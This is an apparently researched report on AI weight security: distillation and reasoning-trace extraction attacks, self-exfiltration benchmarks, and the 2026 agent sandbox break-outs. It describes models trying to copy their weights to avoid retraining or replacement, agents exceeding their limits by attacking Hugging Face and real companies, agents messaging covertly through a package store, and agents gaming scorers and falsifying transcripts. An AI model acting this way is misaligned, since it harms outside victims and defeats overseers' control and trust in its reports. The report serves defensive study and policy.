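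Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests in ten days, and the customers thought the replies came from its Kimi model. Some of the requests contained passwords and surveillance data. The exchange counts overstate the amount of training data, since Moonshot may not have kept every relayed reply and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up transcripts it already had.

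These attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the developers it accuses. Anthropic says it has high confidence in them and describes some of its evidence, such as request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for the core of a July campaign against its own models, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence.

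The two companies faced different detection problems. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one every 100 seconds from each account, day and night, which few human customers would do. On the two days OpenAI describes, 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts, an average of four each. No single account would have stood out, so OpenAI had to recognise a pattern across all of them.

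### Making the answers less useful

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement in coding, offensive hacking or biology tests that Anthropic considers high-risk. At Alibaba's peak rate, collecting 10,000 exchanges would take about five minutes. Banning accounts is too slow to prevent that, so Anthropic also tries to make each transcript less useful for training.

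One defence replaces the reasoning trace with a summary. Another rewrites connector text, the remarks an agent makes between tool calls, which often explain what it has found and what it will try next. Anthropic uses a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, to rewrite remarks of 50 to 500 tokens as shorter paraphrases.

To test the defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models, which have had only general training, on transcripts from its live service. The defences clearly reduced how much this fine-tuning improved scores on agentic coding and hacking tests, but the results for biology were mixed. This may be because biology tests depend more on facts, which summaries preserve better than methods of working.

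This is a good test because it measures what the student learns, not just whether the text looks different. But ai.rud.is gives no figures, and the report calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. As of July, the defences applied only to Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model, though Anthropic had summarised reasoning on earlier models too. A bug weakened the paraphrasing on one product for a few days after the launch.

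A summary of a model's reasoning can still help someone copy the model, even if the reasoning they reconstruct from it doesn't match the original. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which another team asked GPT-5.4 mini 10,000 questions. The team trained a separate model to invent plausible reasoning from the visible answers and summaries, then trained a small Qwen model on the result. The Qwen model scored 76.0 per cent on a maths test, compared with 68.4 per cent after training on the answers alone.

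### Reasoning that moved between models

To continue a conversation, a reasoning model needs its reasoning from earlier turns. To avoid storing this reasoning, providers sent it to customers in encrypted form, so customers couldn't read it. The customer's software returned it with the next request, and the provider's servers decrypted it.

In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green showed that these encrypted traces also worked outside the conversation they came from. Panfilov and colleagues found that the traces worked in other people's accounts and usually in other models from the same provider. The researchers could give a strong model's trace to a weaker model that was less protected against revealing reasoning, and get the weaker model to write out the text. This worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text closely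 tracked the length the provider had billed for, which suggests that most of the text was genuine.

The flaw also endangered people not involved in distillation. Programmers often publish session logs that still contain the encrypted traces. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 traces from public logs and found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials.

Copiers were already exploiting the same weakness. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had extracted Claude's reasoning by moving encrypted traces between conversations, and OpenAI saw a similar method in its July campaign. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the attackers "did not break our encryption". They could instead get the model to reveal the text after the server had decrypted it.

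The providers made changes after Panfilov and colleagues reported the problem, and the original attacks stopped working. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) reports that in August the security company Xint found a way around OpenAI's changes. OpenAI had blocked customers from giving one model's trace directly to a different model, but a feature that condenses long conversations could still carry the reasoning across. OpenAI confirmed the flaw, paid Xint $6,000 and deployed a fix on 23 October. It has not disclosed how the fix works.

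OpenAI announced further protections on 20 November. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the interface now ties each reasoning trace to the messages before it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the interface drops the reasoning that followed. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra.

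That is a large improvement, but a determined copier can test many attacks and keep the ones that work. Anthropic caught one developer trying over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the developer then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If 0.2 per cent of 12,000 techniques worked reliably, the copier would have 24 to choose from. Panfilov and colleagues recommend a more lasting fix, which is to keep the traces on the provider's servers and give customers only a reference number. This takes more storage, but customers then have nothing to decrypt.

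### How much developers should restrict

Distillation is an ordinary training method that developers use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. CNAS notes that OpenAI and others sell tools that let customers do the same. Anthropic accepts this and reserves the word "illicit" for covert, unauthorised copying on an industrial scale, typically through fraud. Using stolen cards and fake identities is wrong whatever one thinks about training on a model's answers. The case against a company that pays for its own account and ignores a ban on such training is much weaker, because the ban was written by the developer of the model being copied. Maldonado argues that governments should take the threat seriously but avoid rules that would harm legitimate users of distillation.

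Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, is less serious than stealing the teacher's weights in one important way. A thief gets the whole model at once, while a copier needs a capable model to start from, as well as chips and time to train it, and may still end up with a weaker model than the teacher. But the student lacks the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the transcripts contain little about either subject. It gives no figures, and the finding deserves an independent test because it is the main safety argument for restricting requests that look ordinary.

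The restrictions also burden honest customers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Anthropic may require a customer to prove their identity if its systems detect signs of abuse. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it to notice when an agent is going wrong. A summary may leave out the step where the agent stopped following instructions.

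Hiding reasoning traces also keeps outside researchers from studying them. The traces that Panfilov and colleagues decoded included passages from GPT models that were hard for a person to follow, which matters to anyone who hopes to monitor models by reading their reasoning. Outsiders could see those passages only because of the flaw. Developers could give vetted researchers access to full traces without showing them to every customer, although each exception creates another account to protect.

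### When theft becomes the easier route

Better distillation defences also make the weights more attractive to steal. A company that can cheaply get most of what it wants through fake accounts has little reason to risk an expensive break-in, but it has more reason if that route closes. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists such defences and stricter customer checks among the reasons it expects the incentive for theft to grow, according to ai.rud.is. CNAS treats espionage and distillation as two ways for Chinese developers to catch up.

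Companies that copy models switch targets when one becomes harder to copy. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and moved to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, which it considered less well protected. But it was still using public interfaces. Stealing weights takes different skills, and many companies that can write a distillation program could not defeat SL3 defences without a state's help.

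Tightening the interface leaves rivals who still want the model with fewer alternatives to stealing its weights. This effect is likely to be strongest for rivals with access to an intelligence service, and weak as long as any comparable model remains easy to distil, but nobody has measured it. It does not justify leaving the interface open, since distillation already gives rivals much of what they want, but a developer who tightens the interface should strengthen the protection of the weights at the same time.

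## Self-exfiltration: what it would take and what tests measure

In 2023 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* that developers should test whether their models can self-exfiltrate, that is, copy their own weights out of the developer's control. He started from abilities that researchers were already measuring, such as persuading people and finding security flaws. A model would probably need to combine several of these to steal its own weights.

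The danger of self-exfiltration depends on whether a model can copy itself out and whether it would try. Most tests tell the model to make a copy, so they measure ability. To measure inclination, researchers give the model the opportunity without the instruction and see what it does.

### Leaving the company or staying inside

A model could also run an unauthorised copy of itself on its developer's own machines. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes two forms this could take. One is a complete copy with its own AI chips. The other is a program that has privileged access to the company's existing model service, so it doesn't need to access the weights file.

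A model that copies itself inside the developer's network avoids some of the hardest steps, because the chips are already there and nothing has to leave the network. The developer can at least shut the internal copy down after finding it, but by then it may have led to an external copy. Anthropic lists weight theft among the harms an unmonitored copy might do before anyone caught it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made these deployments highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop them. METR expected that to change substantially within months. The companies gave METR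 unusual access, but each could have withdrawn from the study without public notice.

### The steps a model would have to complete

| Step | What stands in the way | How much hacking skill helps |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the weights | Guarded servers, few accounts with access, two-party authorisation | A great deal |
| Move them out | Egress limits, isolated networks, output checks | Less, if hardware enforces the limits |
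| Obtain computers and money | Identity checks at banks and cloud companies | A great deal |
| Run the copy | The need for many connected AI chips | Little |
| Keep it running | Bills, technical faults, cloud companies and investigators | Somewhat |

The first step is harder than it sounds, because an agent's commands don't normally run on the machine that holds its weights. A reply to the online essay *But have the weights left the server* describes the usual arrangement, in which one server runs the model, another keeps track of the agent's task, and a third carries out the agent's commands. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox on the third server would still have to get into the server that runs the model, which developers guard much more heavily.

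A model that is good at finding software flaws weakens this protection most, because access rules are software. Such a model could also avoid identity checks by breaking into a computer instead of renting one. But hacking skill doesn't reduce the number of chips the copy needs, and a model the size of Kimi K3 needs a cluster.

If each of the five steps succeeds 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds only 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). If each step improves to 90 per cent, the chain succeeds 59 per cent of the time. A model can therefore go from rarely completing the chain to usually completing it without a dramatic improvement at any one step. Defenders benefit from the same arithmetic, since holding a single step to a 1 per cent success rate keeps the whole chain below 1 per cent.

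### RepliBench and the missing steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench to test these skills separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining weights, obtaining computers and money, installing a copy, and keeping it running. Some tasks require the model to pass the identity checks that financial services use, or to buy computing time from a cloud company.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in 7 per cent of independent attempts has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰). A thief whose first failure raises the alarm would need a much higher success rate per attempt.

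AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 tracks results on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. The best models did well at obtaining computers and money, but struggled to install a copy of themselves and keep it running. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. RepliBench didn't test this, because it scored each skill separately.

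### From separate skills to a working copy

In other tests in 2025, agents had to make a working copy of a model. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the success rate within one family of Qwen models rose from 0 per cent with 7 billion weights to 40 per cent with 32 billion and 100 per cent with 72 billion. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) compared an overloaded service, where making more copies was a legitimate solution, with a situation where the agent faced shutdown and had to escape. Many models never managed to escape.

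Earlier tests had given the agent access to the target computer from the start. In May 2026 Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, instead told each agent to hack a computer running a flawed web application, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the model. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The Qwen models copied their own weights. Customers can't download the weights of Claude or GPT models, so the researchers had those models copy Qwen's weights.

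| Model | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 58% | 56% | 33% |

When the Claude models failed, it was mostly after breaking into the target. Opus 4 took control of the target every time but usually failed to transfer the weights, and Opus 4.5 usually failed to get the copy working. Opus 4.6 could complete nearly every step. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4 did so in 33 per cent of its 36 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent.

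These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures would reduce its success rate to 15 per cent. Excluding refusals makes sense in a test of ability, particularly for open-weight models, whose users can remove the refusals.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started the smaller Qwen3.6 model once on a computer in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. Each machine had a different flaw. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable. In separate tests with the larger Qwen3.5 model, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. At those rates, about one attempt in a thousand would complete all three copies without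 human help.

As these abilities grew, developers gave them less weight in their policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3 protections, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release. The change matters less at Anthropic because it already applies ASL-3 protections to its most capable models.

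### What the tests leave out

Each target in Air and colleagues' tests had one easily exploited flaw, and nobody was defending the targets. They had no web application firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection. The application also stored login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The researchers told the agent which computer to attack. On the open internet, it would first have to find a vulnerable machine with enough GPU memory, which they think is probably the main obstacle.

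The weights were even less realistic than the targets. They were on the agent's own machine, with no access controls or egress limit, so the test skipped the steps that a leading developer guards most heavily. In some runs the agent downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face, which it couldn't do with a model whose weights are secret. The largest Qwen model was about 119 gigabytes, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, sending that file would take about 26 hours, and Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take two weeks.

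Other features of the tests may make the models look less capable than they are. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or adapt the surrounding software to particular Qwen models. Developers have released much stronger models since May 2026, and these would probably do better against the same targets. Opus 4.6 already succeeded 81 per cent of the time, so the test can measure little further progress and harder targets would now be more informative.

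A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, as AISI saw in a few cases. AISI searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming and found none, but acknowledged that its monitor might have missed some. The problem is worse when testing whether a model would try to escape, because a model that ignores an opportunity may have recognised that it was fake, whereas a model that copies itself when told to has shown that it can.

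### Whether a model would try

Models have tried to take their own weights in experiments designed to provoke such attempts. Willison, in *OpenAI o1 System Card*, quotes a 2024 example in which OpenAI's o1 found memos calling it misaligned and announcing its replacement. In 2 per cent of these cases, it tried to copy its supposed weights and overwrite the new model. Air and colleagues cite another experiment from that year, in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model then tried to take its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent of control trials.

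In a pilot version of its later risk reports, Anthropic (2025) found Opus 4 less inclined to escape. The model tried to leave only in unusual conversations that led it, over many turns, to believe that leaving was ethically right. It didn't try on its own initiative, even when an escape seemed very likely to succeed. But when a test placed it on an outside server, it usually carried on with whatever goals its instructions set and seemed unlikely to report that it had left. A model that wouldn't choose to escape may therefore still cooperate with the person or system that moved it.

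A model could also exfiltrate its weights without having escape as a goal. Anthropic thinks that if Mythos Preview attempted this, it would most likely be as an extreme workaround during a long, difficult task for which outside computers would be useful. Anthropic considers such an attempt unlikely, but tests for hidden goals could miss the risk because the model's goal would just be to finish the task.

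### Anthropic's argument that it would catch an attempt

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that a model would need so much planning to steal its own weights that it would probably reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. The model would also be likely to fail at first, for example by running into a security measure. Monitoring would then probably detect the failed attempt, and staff could add protections before the next one. Anthropic also argues that an escaped copy would probably do less harm than other kinds of sabotage, and that the benefit of catching a model in the act might even outweigh the damage from a successful escape.

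The reports rate how much each factor reduces the risk. Their ratings have fallen as the models have improved.

| Factor | Opus 4 (2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and detection | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Security of the weights | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Limited ability to survive outside | Moderate | Weak | Not listed separately |
| Lack of inclination | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
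| Limited harm from an escape | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The categories changed slightly between reports, so the ratings aren't perfectly comparable. The security rating can also fall without Anthropic weakening its controls, because the same controls offer less protection against a more capable model. But the pattern matters because the argument now depends mainly on the model not trying to escape and on an escape not doing much harm, and both claims are harder to test than whether a security control works.

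METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which drew on the unredacted report, agrees that the risk from Opus 4 was very low but finds that Anthropic may have been overconfident about monitoring. Anthropic had good evidence that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR did not think this showed that the model couldn't hide simple thoughts about a misaligned goal. Opus 4's limited abilities kept the risk low despite this, but later models are much more capable.

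The Next Web reports that by August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the overall risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi was not convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from taking its own weights. He doubted that staff would notice, because Anthropic had overlooked its models' unintended internet access during an evaluation until the events at OpenAI prompted a review. He also rejected the argument that the harm would be limited, and saw no reason to assume that the escape of Anthropic's strongest internal model wouldn't be "quite bad".

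Zvi's objection about harm is persuasive, since Anthropic itself accepts that criminals could steal the weights from a copy in a less secure place, even if that copy fails to sustain itself. His objection about detection is harder to judge from outside, because overlooking internet access in a test environment doesn't show that the company would overlook terabytes leaving its most heavily guarded servers.

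A direct test would help settle whether a model could get its own weights out. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had no such test for Opus 4. In February 2026, it said that finding a model of similar ability that could remove weights, or other data of comparable size and protection, would undermine its assessment. A developer could check for this by telling a model to steal a large dummy file guarded in the same way as the real weights. Such a test would include the access controls and egress limits that Air and colleagues had to leave out.

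### No known case

As of December 2026, no model is publicly known to have removed its own frontier weights from its developer's control. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the essay *But have the weights left the server* called on OpenAI to prove that no copy had escaped, since the company had taken days to notice the break-out. One commenter knew of no disclosure or other reason to suspect that the weights had left. Others argued that the weights were almost certainly on separate, better-protected servers. The essay's author agreed that an escape was unlikely but thought OpenAI should still have to prove that none had happened.

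Records of outgoing network traffic could provide much of the evidence that a model's weights have not been copied out. A developer that logs all traffic leaving the servers with access to the weights can compare the amount it cannot explain with the smallest size to which a thief could compress the file. If the unexplained traffic is far smaller, no complete copy left by that route. The developer would also have to show that nobody had tampered with the logs.

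Such records wouldn't rule out every kind of escape. Another commenter pointed out that the software that runs an agent could leave without the weights and keep using the model through stolen credentials. The developer could stop this by cancelling the credentials, as Anthropic did when contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview, but would first need to know which ones the agent had taken.

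## Isolating AI agents, and the break-outs of 2026

A model trying to take its own weights would first have to escape its sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which an AI agent's commands run. In July and August 2026, four organisations disclosed that agents they were testing for hacking skill had attacked outsiders over the internet, though none reported a theft of weights.

| Whose test | How the agents got online | What brought it to light |
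|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in a service they were allowed to use | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI's own alert came later |
| Anthropic | A connection that a testing partner left open by mistake | A review of old transcripts |
| AISI | Internet access that staff gave them on purpose | A security alert about outgoing data |
| Meta | A connection that the same partner left open by mistake | A press report, which Meta confirmed |

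Only OpenAI's agents escaped in the strict sense, by breaking through a boundary. The others used a connection that was already there.

### What a sandbox is made of

A container is the boundary that uses the fewest computing resources. It gives a program its own view of the files and network, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a program in a container can call on much of it. A single kernel flaw of the right kind may therefore give an agent control of the whole machine and every other container on it.

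A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An agent that breaks that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To escape, it also needs a flaw in the hypervisor underneath, which exposes much less to attack than the kernel does. A micro virtual machine simulates only a few devices and so exposes even less. A separate physical computer is safer still, but running thousands of agents at once this way is expensive.

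Network rules limit what the agent can contact. Something outside the sandbox has to enforce them, because an agent with administrator rights inside could rewrite any rule stored there. Each service the rules permit is a possible way out. If the sandbox can contact a software package repository, and the repository can contact the internet, an agent that takes over the repository can reach the internet through it.

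Passwords and keys belong outside the agent's isolated environment, because an agent that escapes with a key can go on using it elsewhere. If the agent needs a paid service, for example, a relay outside that environment can hold the key and add it to permitted requests.

These boundaries have to withstand many attempts. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and a developer runs 20,000 agents independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 86 per cent (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). If the agents can also communicate, one escape may be enough to let all the others out.

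### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in containers with no direct internet access. They installed software from Artifactory, an OpenAI-hosted package store that could fetch packages from outside.

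The store had already failed to isolate agents in May. Agents in training runs were leaving each other notes in it, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both. On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning the next day. The on-call staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop.

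The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the login that all the agents had shared, and resumed testing on 7 July. The people who led that response did not know the agents had been using the store as a message board.

By 8 July, agents were back on the internet through the rebuilt package store, and they soon had a new message board. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their containers. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network rules blocked it, so it went through the package store instead. The flaws in the store were zero-days, which OpenAI couldn't have patched in advance, but a store with no outside connection, filled beforehand with approved packages, would have closed this route.

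### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials publicly exposed online and posted them for the other agents. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

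The agents didn't need what they were looking for, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but agrees that the attack did not improve their scores.

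Some agents also falsified the record of their actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained output that didn't come from the command shown. Wijk and colleagues saw only small, obvious tests, in which the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the altered output in the transcripts it gave the researchers, unless its monitors read a different record. To trust its logs, a developer has to record commands from outside the sandbox.

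Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes software that used language models to sort security alerts and connect related ones. The company could tell that an autonomous system was behind the attack but did not know whose it was. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the requests, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events.

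OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's first useful alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and concerned activity inside OpenAI. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which connected the two investigations.

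### What the agents reached inside OpenAI

The alert on 19 July concerned agents that had attacked OpenAI's own systems. They used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the machine running it. They then gained administrator control of a research cluster, obtained access tokens for cloud services that store secrets, manage identities and build software, and created connections that may have exposed a limited part of the research systems to the internet. In a separate run that day, agents based on another unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to gain administrator control again.

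This was a more serious warning for weight security than the attack on Hugging Face, because a secrets service holds the passwords and keys for other systems, which a thief looking for weights would want. OpenAI reports no theft of weights and no effect on customer data. It had locked down the research model's weights by 23 July, and later moved them to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. The outside researchers did not examine this part of the incident, so the public evidence for it comes only from OpenAI.

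### Three cases in 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own evaluations for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. All six involved test environments run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

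In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In each run, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be an attack if it was on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026.

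An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic found it encouraging that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

The earliest incident was in April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. US congressman Casar (2026) argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers to him suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. He also complained that the company had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their containers in the past year. That figure would matter more for weight security than these three cases, because the partner's test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems.

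### Internet access on purpose, and Meta's case

AISI compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, in 122 runs with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malware into an open-source project and used fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

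The agents ran in separate virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's other systems. But they were not isolated from one another, because they could all use the same public websites. One agent left messages there for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had set up.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. There was no monitor built to watch the evaluation itself.

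Meta's case resembles Anthropic's. According to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by its testing partner, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Irregular. One supplier's mistakes can therefore affect several developers. In a letter to Meta, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) named the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned the company's containment, monitoring and process for authorising tests with weaker safeguards.

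### New rules for testing agents

At the end of August, Anthropic published rules for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. It also applies them to its own tests.

| Rule | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| No internet by default; the only outside connection is to the model's interface, with the keys kept outside the sandbox | AISI's agents had open access |
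| Check the configuration before every evaluation | The mistakes at Irregular went unnoticed for months |
| Have the model look for flaws in its own sandbox first, under close supervision | OpenAI's agents found the flaws before its staff did |
| Confirm that each task can be solved | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks |
| Give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment | Claude took real systems for simulated ones |
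| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and traffic live, and end any run that goes out of scope | Anthropic found its cases by reading old transcripts |

In the supervised search, the model first reads the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. It makes the attempt without internet access and, ideally, inside a second sandbox. An evaluator who needs to give a model internet access has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far.

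Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations while it moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and built a classifier to detect escape attempts. When the classifier flags a command, it stops the command from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic adapted the classifier for use in training, where a model might otherwise learn to evade it.

OpenAI removed the package store from its research environment and required agents there to run in micro virtual machines. It now puts high-risk work behind two independent layers of network rules. Automated monitors read the agents' reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding live monitoring.

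OpenAI believes its new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may partly reflect hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise this behaviour after studying the incident. An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. In June the staff on call received an alert but let the run continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the better monitors.

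### How well the new sandboxes hold

There is little public evidence on whether these sandboxes can hold current models. Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach something outside. It did find that models had used configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. The transcripts show how models behaved while working on other tasks, which is a weaker test than telling them to escape. Anthropic has also had unreleased models attack the software behind its virtual machines, but its August account did not include a success rate.

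Even if a model tries to escape 1,000 times in such a test and never succeeds, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 30 escapes. The number should be far lower in actual use, because most agents don't try to escape, but OpenAI's experience shows that some will try without being told to. Evaluators also have to repeat the test for each stronger model and after each change to the sandbox.

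### Faulty operations or misaligned models

In July, Anthropic judged its cases to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. The models had a false description of their surroundings and an order to attack. OpenAI's incident also had operational causes, including a shared login, an alert that didn't stop the run and tasks that may have been impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they had the instructions and software it uses for customers.

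But these mistakes do not explain why agents continued when they had reason to stop. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, yet over 90 per cent of those already established on the message board quickly joined in. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning. Impossible tasks do not fully explain this either, since some of AISI's agents went out of bounds despite having the information to solve the task properly.

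By the end of August, Anthropic was citing two alignment failures as well as the operational one: motivated reasoning, with the models interpreting evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. OpenAI also calls its agents' behaviour misaligned. The evidence supports this later view, because operational mistakes explain how most of the agents got online but not what they did once they knew or suspected that their targets were real.

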